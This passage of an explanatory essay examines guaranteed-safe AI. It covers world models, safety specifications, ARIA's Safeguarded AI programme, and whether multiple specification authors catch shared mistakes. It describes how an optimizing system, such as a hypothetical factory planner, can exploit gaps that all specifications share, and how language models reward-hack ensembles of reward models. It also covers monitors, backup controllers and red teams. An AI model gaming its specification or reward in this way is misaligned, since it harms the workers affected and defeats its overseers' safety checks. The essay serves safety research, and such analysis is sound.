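- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
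- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the robot arm, the world model would cover how the arm moves and how people walk around the factory. The specification might limit the chance of an injury to one in a million per shift. The world model needs only an upper bound on how fast people move, not a prediction of where each person will walk, but the proof then has to cover every path within that bound. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't.

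If the world model is wrong, the proof may not hold in the factory. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this risk. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps. A system that provably stays safe for those n steps in the model will then stay safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 10,000 and n at 1,000, this is about 90 percent. Adding specifications won't raise the figure if they all rely on the same world model. The definition of *person* may also be part of that model, and then every author would inherit a definition that leaves out the cleaner with the broom.

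### Who would write the specification

Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, a guarantee can rest on one specification, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. They think using several may be desirable because adequate specifications are hard to formulate. They also suggest that AI systems could generate cases where two candidate specifications differ, much as software finds traces that distinguish temporal logic specifications. But they don't propose that separate authors write the same specification and compare the results.

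They do multiply failure rates for other components, assuming these fail independently. Their examples are different kinds of sensor on a self-driving car and different AI models that screen for malicious inputs.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first director, Dalrymple (2024), planned a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed specifications, in areas such as power grids and clinical trials. Teams of people would audit the world models. Dalrymple also warned that a system might provably follow a specification that some of the people it affects had no part in, and planned a way for different groups to deliberate about acceptable risks.

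The programme has since changed course. In November 2025 ARIA (2025) explained that it had dropped an £18 million plan to develop specialized machine-learning systems because it now expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and focuses on tools for formal verification, which will be applied first to cybersecurity. By December 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects were sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

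Ammann expects AI to do more of the proving, so people would mainly have to check specifications and assumptions. The plan includes tools that expose edge cases and hidden assumptions, and tools that help several people state their requirements when each knows part of what is needed. Combining what a logician and a machine operator know would be useful, but each would have to write the whole requirement, rather than only their own part, to produce two versions that can be compared.

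### The argument reconstructed

None of these documents sets out a safety argument based on separate authors. An advocate could build one from their suggestions, with four premises:

1. Separate authors make different mistakes.
2. Comparing their specifications exposes the differences.
3. People settle those differences correctly.
4. The mistakes that remain concern situations that the system will rarely meet.

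If all four are true, an AI system that provably meets the resulting specification should seldom do anything its client would reject.

#### Different mistakes

The evidence supports a weaker premise, that separate authors differ in some of their mistakes. In the programming experiments, a vote among three programs reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 460. Estimates from the temporal logic surveys suggest that a second author would repeat 6 to 30 percent of the first author's mistakes. Replacing people with AI models may not help, since more accurate models have more errors in common.

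People who write reward functions also share habits. A reward function gives an AI system points for what it does, and the system learns to collect as many as possible. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth and colleagues observed that experts writing such functions typically judged how good each action was in each situation, although the learning system maximizes the total over time. Suppose two authors both give the robot arm one point for every second it holds a box and ten points for packing it. An arm that holds the same box for a minute then earns more than one that packs it at once. Authors who both think about one action at a time could easily make this mistake, even if they choose different numbers, because holding a box seems better than holding none.

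#### Exposing the differences

Software can compare two temporal logic formulas, but guaranteed-safe specifications may be much harder to compare. Dalrymple's example limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Another author might count every injury. To find a case where the two specifications disagree, software has to estimate what happens both with and without the AI's actions, and both estimates depend on the world model.

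Some specifications would also use neural networks to recognize things that are hard to define, such as an injured person. If both authors use the same network, comparing their specifications won't reveal its mistakes. If they use different networks, the comparison may turn up many differences that nobody can easily explain.

#### Settling them correctly

A client may misjudge an example or tire of answering questions. AI systems that affect many people also have more than one client. The factory owner might accept a risk that the maintenance crew would reject, without either being mistaken.

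*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls such disagreement a fundamentally unsolvable problem, but notes that many institutions accept voting as a way to manage it. ARIA has funded six teams to study how specifications can reflect society's values. One of their projects supported *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which applies social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences.

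Voting is a reasonable way to choose between preferences but a poor way to find mistakes, so a project needs to know why its authors disagree before it counts votes. If three managers think nobody ever works beside a moving arm and one technician knows that people do, the majority should not settle the question.

### Rare situations and systems that look for them

The premise that the remaining mistakes will rarely matter is plausible for a conventional controller. Suppose neither of two specifications counts a cleaner who reaches across the painted line as a person in the zone. If the cleaner does this once a week for a few seconds, the arm may run for years without hitting anyone.

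Now suppose an AI system plans the whole packing area to maximize the number of boxes packed per hour. Output drops whenever someone enters the zone, because the arm has to stop. The system could avoid this by placing the parts that workers need just inside the line, where workers can reach them from outside. The arm would never have to stop, and both specifications would allow this layout, but workers would reach towards a moving arm hundreds of times a day. The system could choose this layout simply because it packs more boxes, without intending any harm or knowing that the definition is faulty.

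A small calculation shows how quickly search can turn a rare event into a likely one. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a shared gap, and any such plan scores higher than all the others. A system that picks an allowed plan at random will exploit the gap once in a million times. If it considers N random plans and picks the best, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

This is 0.1 percent for a thousand plans, 63 percent for a million and over 99.9 percent for ten million. A system that improves its plan step by step could find the gap in fewer attempts if plans close to it also score well. But optimization makes a gap less dangerous if exploiting it doesn't help the system reach its goal. A system optimized to pack boxes gains nothing by keeping the arm still forever, even if a faulty formula allows it.

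Having several authors also helps less when a system searches for gaps. Suppose a single author leaves 20 profitable gaps and a comparison with other authors reduces them to two. The table gives the chance that the system enters at least one gap in a year:

| Chance of entering each gap | 20 gaps | 2 gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, by accident | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50%, through optimization | nearly 100% | 75% |
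| 90%, through optimization | nearly 100% | 99% |

Removing nine out of ten gaps cuts the accidental risk by a factor of ten, but does little to reduce the risk from a system that will probably find any remaining gap.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations may stop doing so when a system optimizes for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. They conclude that a safety specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for a system that plans well. They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by exceeding it. Once the risk of injury is below the limit, for instance, the robot arm has no incentive to reduce it more. This removes the pressure to distort the safety measure, but the arm still benefits from packing more boxes, and the specification may fail to forbid its most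 productive plan when it should.

Attackers look for gaps in a specification, and a proof that software meets the specification doesn't stop an attack that its authors never considered. ARIA plans to have a central red team, a group that plays the attacker, test each verified system it funds through its cybersecurity call. If the red team breaks into a component whose proof is valid, the specification or an assumption must have left something out. The red team doesn't rely on the authors' idea of what matters, so it can find mistakes that all the authors share.

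### Requiring every specification, a majority or an average

A project can also keep several specifications in force instead of settling on one. Suppose three authors each rate five plans for the packing area from 0 to 10 for risk to people, and each would allow any plan they score 4 or lower.

| Plan | Boxes per hour | A | B | C | Really safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone comes near | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
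| Slow down whenever anyone comes near | 80 | 2 | 2 | 6 | yes |
| Keep moving while a technician is inside | 90 | 0 | 5 | 5 | no |
| Restart as soon as the sensor reads "clear" | 100 | 2 | 2 | 9 | no |
| Put parts where workers can reach them from outside | 120 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

The system chooses the most productive plan that it may use. Under every rule, it chooses the last plan, because all three authors overlooked the danger. If somebody notices and removes that plan, the choice depends on the rule:

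- If all three authors must allow the plan, the system stops whenever anyone comes near. This is safe.
- If two authors are enough, the system restarts as soon as the sensor reads "clear". Only C saw the danger, and the others outvoted C.
- If the average score must be 4 or less, the system keeps moving while a technician is inside. A's score of 0 cancels out the concerns of B and C.

Requiring every specification to hold is the only rule under which one author's correct objection always stops a plan. It also lets one author's mistaken objection stop a plan. At the factory, such an objection rules out slowing down, so the factory packs 60 boxes an hour instead of 80. If each author has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly forbidding a harmless plan, three authors will all allow it 73 percent of the time, and ten authors 35 percent of the time. If each author also has an independent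 10 percent chance of overlooking a danger, all three will overlook it 0.1 percent of the time, while a majority will overlook it 2.8 percent of the time. Adding authors under this rule quickly makes the system more restrictive but does little to catch a danger that nearly everyone overlooks.

Even one deliberately cautious specification can reject too much. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests ruling out a virus's ability to infect people by checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

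Several specifications can also be impossible to satisfy together. If one author requires the arm to stay still when someone enters and another requires it to lower any load it is carrying, no controller can do both. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies decisions that must satisfy every constraint when it takes effort to find out what people will accept. Its algorithms use just enough queries to find an acceptable option, which may be a random choice among several, or to certify that none exists. With such a certificate, the factory would at least know that its authors need to discuss their requirements with each other.

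A system can also use disagreement between objectives to judge how much to trust them. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2021) treats a conflict between two learned reward functions as a sign that at least one rests on a mistaken assumption. The system then considers a wider range of possible rewards, which makes it more cautious but leaves it with less guidance from the reward functions. The paper's method balances caution and guidance in a toy environment. When both reward functions make the same mistake, they don't conflict over it, so the system doesn't become more cautious.

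### Evidence from reward models

The most relevant evidence about optimizing against several objectives comes from training language models. Developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, which is an AI model that has learned from people's judgements to score answers. If training goes too far, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models resembles a group of authors who each describe what people want slightly differently.

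The simplest way to combine their scores is a weighted average, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two more cautious rules that Coste and colleagues tried in 2023. One uses the lowest score in the ensemble, much like requiring every specification to hold. The other subtracts a penalty when the scores vary. In the factory example, this penalty would lower the scores of the three plans the authors disagree on, but not the score of the plan they all wrongly consider safe.

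Also in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the reward models share some errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a model trained on an ensemble of n reward models approaches the best achievable result as n grows, provided the reward models' errors are unbiased, meaning they cancel out on average. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many reward models. But developers often build an ensemble's reward models from the same base model, which can give them correlated errors that averaging doesn't remove.

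The standard formula for an average shows how strong this effect is. If each reward model's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ρ at 0.3, the average of ten reward models has 37 percent of the variance of a single model, compared with 10 percent if the models were independent. Adding more models cannot bring the figure below 30 percent, which is about what three independent models would achieve.

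*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates an ensemble's errors into a part that all members share and a part that differs between them. Disagreement among the members reveals only the second part. The paper also cites Gleave and Irving (2022), who found that using an ensemble to choose which examples people should label worked no better than choosing at random. If the members are too similar, their disagreements may not point to the examples where human judgement would help most.

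The paper also cites a result from Chen (2026) that how often all models fail together can't be determined from correlations between pairs of them. Suppose there are four equally common situations, and three authors are each wrong about two of them. If A is wrong about situations 1 and 2, B about 1 and 3, and C about 1 and 4, all three are wrong about situation 1. If C is instead wrong about 2 and 3, all three are never wrong together. Yet in both cases, any two authors share exactly one mistake. A project that measures only pairs therefore can't tell whether a third author would catch the mistakes that the first two share.

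Training also tends to produce answers unlike any that the reward models learned from. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization* notes that all the models in an ensemble may make the same errors on such answers. This is a particular concern for safety because an optimizer may move from answers the models judge accurately to ones they all misjudge. Reward models aren't formal specifications, and two people who learned about a factory in different ways might share fewer errors than two copies of a base model. But these results support the conclusion of the factory example, that redundancy protects less when a system optimizes against it.

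### Why testing cannot establish a tiny joint error rate

Testing whether the authors' remaining mistakes matter is impractical when the required failure rate is very low, and Butler and Finelli showed that this is true even without an optimizer. If a system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, its average time to failure has to be about ten billion hours. An engineer testing ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure, and one testing 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

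Redundancy is appealing because three moderately reliable programs are much easier to test than one extremely reliable one, but testing them separately can't establish how often they would fail together. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that run once per second and vote on the result, each failing once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance of a wrong vote within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

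Running the programs together and seeing no coincident failure is also not enough to show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92 percent chance of showing no coincident failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would estimate that the vote fails three times in ten billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

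Specifications are even harder to test. A shared mistake causes no disagreement between the authors, so someone who knows the client's intent has to judge each example. To show with 95 percent confidence that two authors are wrong together on fewer than one example in a million, the client would have to judge about three million random examples and find no shared mistake. At one minute each, this would take about 25 working years, and no client judges accurately enough to support such a claim. The result would also apply only to examples like those tested, whereas an optimizing system may create quite different situations.

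### What a safety case can still claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can include the claim that the AI system meets every specification, as long as it names the world model the proof depends on. It can also describe how the authors worked separately, which differences the comparison exposed and who settled them. If the developers planted errors in a copy of the specification, the safety case can include the number that reviewers found, though planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

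The safety case should not rely on multiplying the authors' error rates. If each author misstates one requirement in a hundred, multiplication gives a joint error rate of one in 10,000. If the second author repeats 6 to 30 percent of the first author's mistakes, the rate is between 6 and 30 in 10,000. This estimate covers only mistakes in translating a sentence, not anything the client forgot to mention. It is also a share of requirements, and converting it into a probability of injury requires knowing how likely the system is to exploit each mistake.

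Critics of guaranteed-safe AI object that no specification will capture everything people mean by safety. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that it doesn't have to, because a specification can be deliberately cautious and apply to a single, well-understood setting such as a power grid. The paper doesn't claim that the approach would work for a chatbot, because natural language is too open-ended. It adds that most other approaches to AI safety face the same gap between intent and specification, and that different people can at least inspect a written specification.

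They also propose a backup controller. The verifier then has to prove only that the main AI system stays where the backup can still bring it to safety, which may be easier to specify than safety in general. A monitor switches to the backup if events no longer match the world model. This would protect the factory against many errors in the model, but not necessarily against the layout that has workers reaching across the line. If the world model correctly predicts that they will do so, the monitor won't switch to the backup. A protection based on a different principle, such as motors too weak to injure anyone, would work however the authors had defined a person.

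The defenders' best reply is to use optimization to find the gaps before the system goes into service. AI systems would look for surprising consequences of a specification and show them to people. In the factory, a planner could search a simulation for the most productive layouts that all the specifications allow, and the owner could review them. This can expose mistakes that comparing specifications can't, because it works even when the authors agree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scalable methods for finding such loopholes among its research priorities.

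The search would have to be at least as thorough as the system that will later run the factory, and the simulation would have to include workers who reach across the line. Somebody would also have to recognize the danger. The owner might notice only that output had doubled, so the maintenance crew should review the layouts too.
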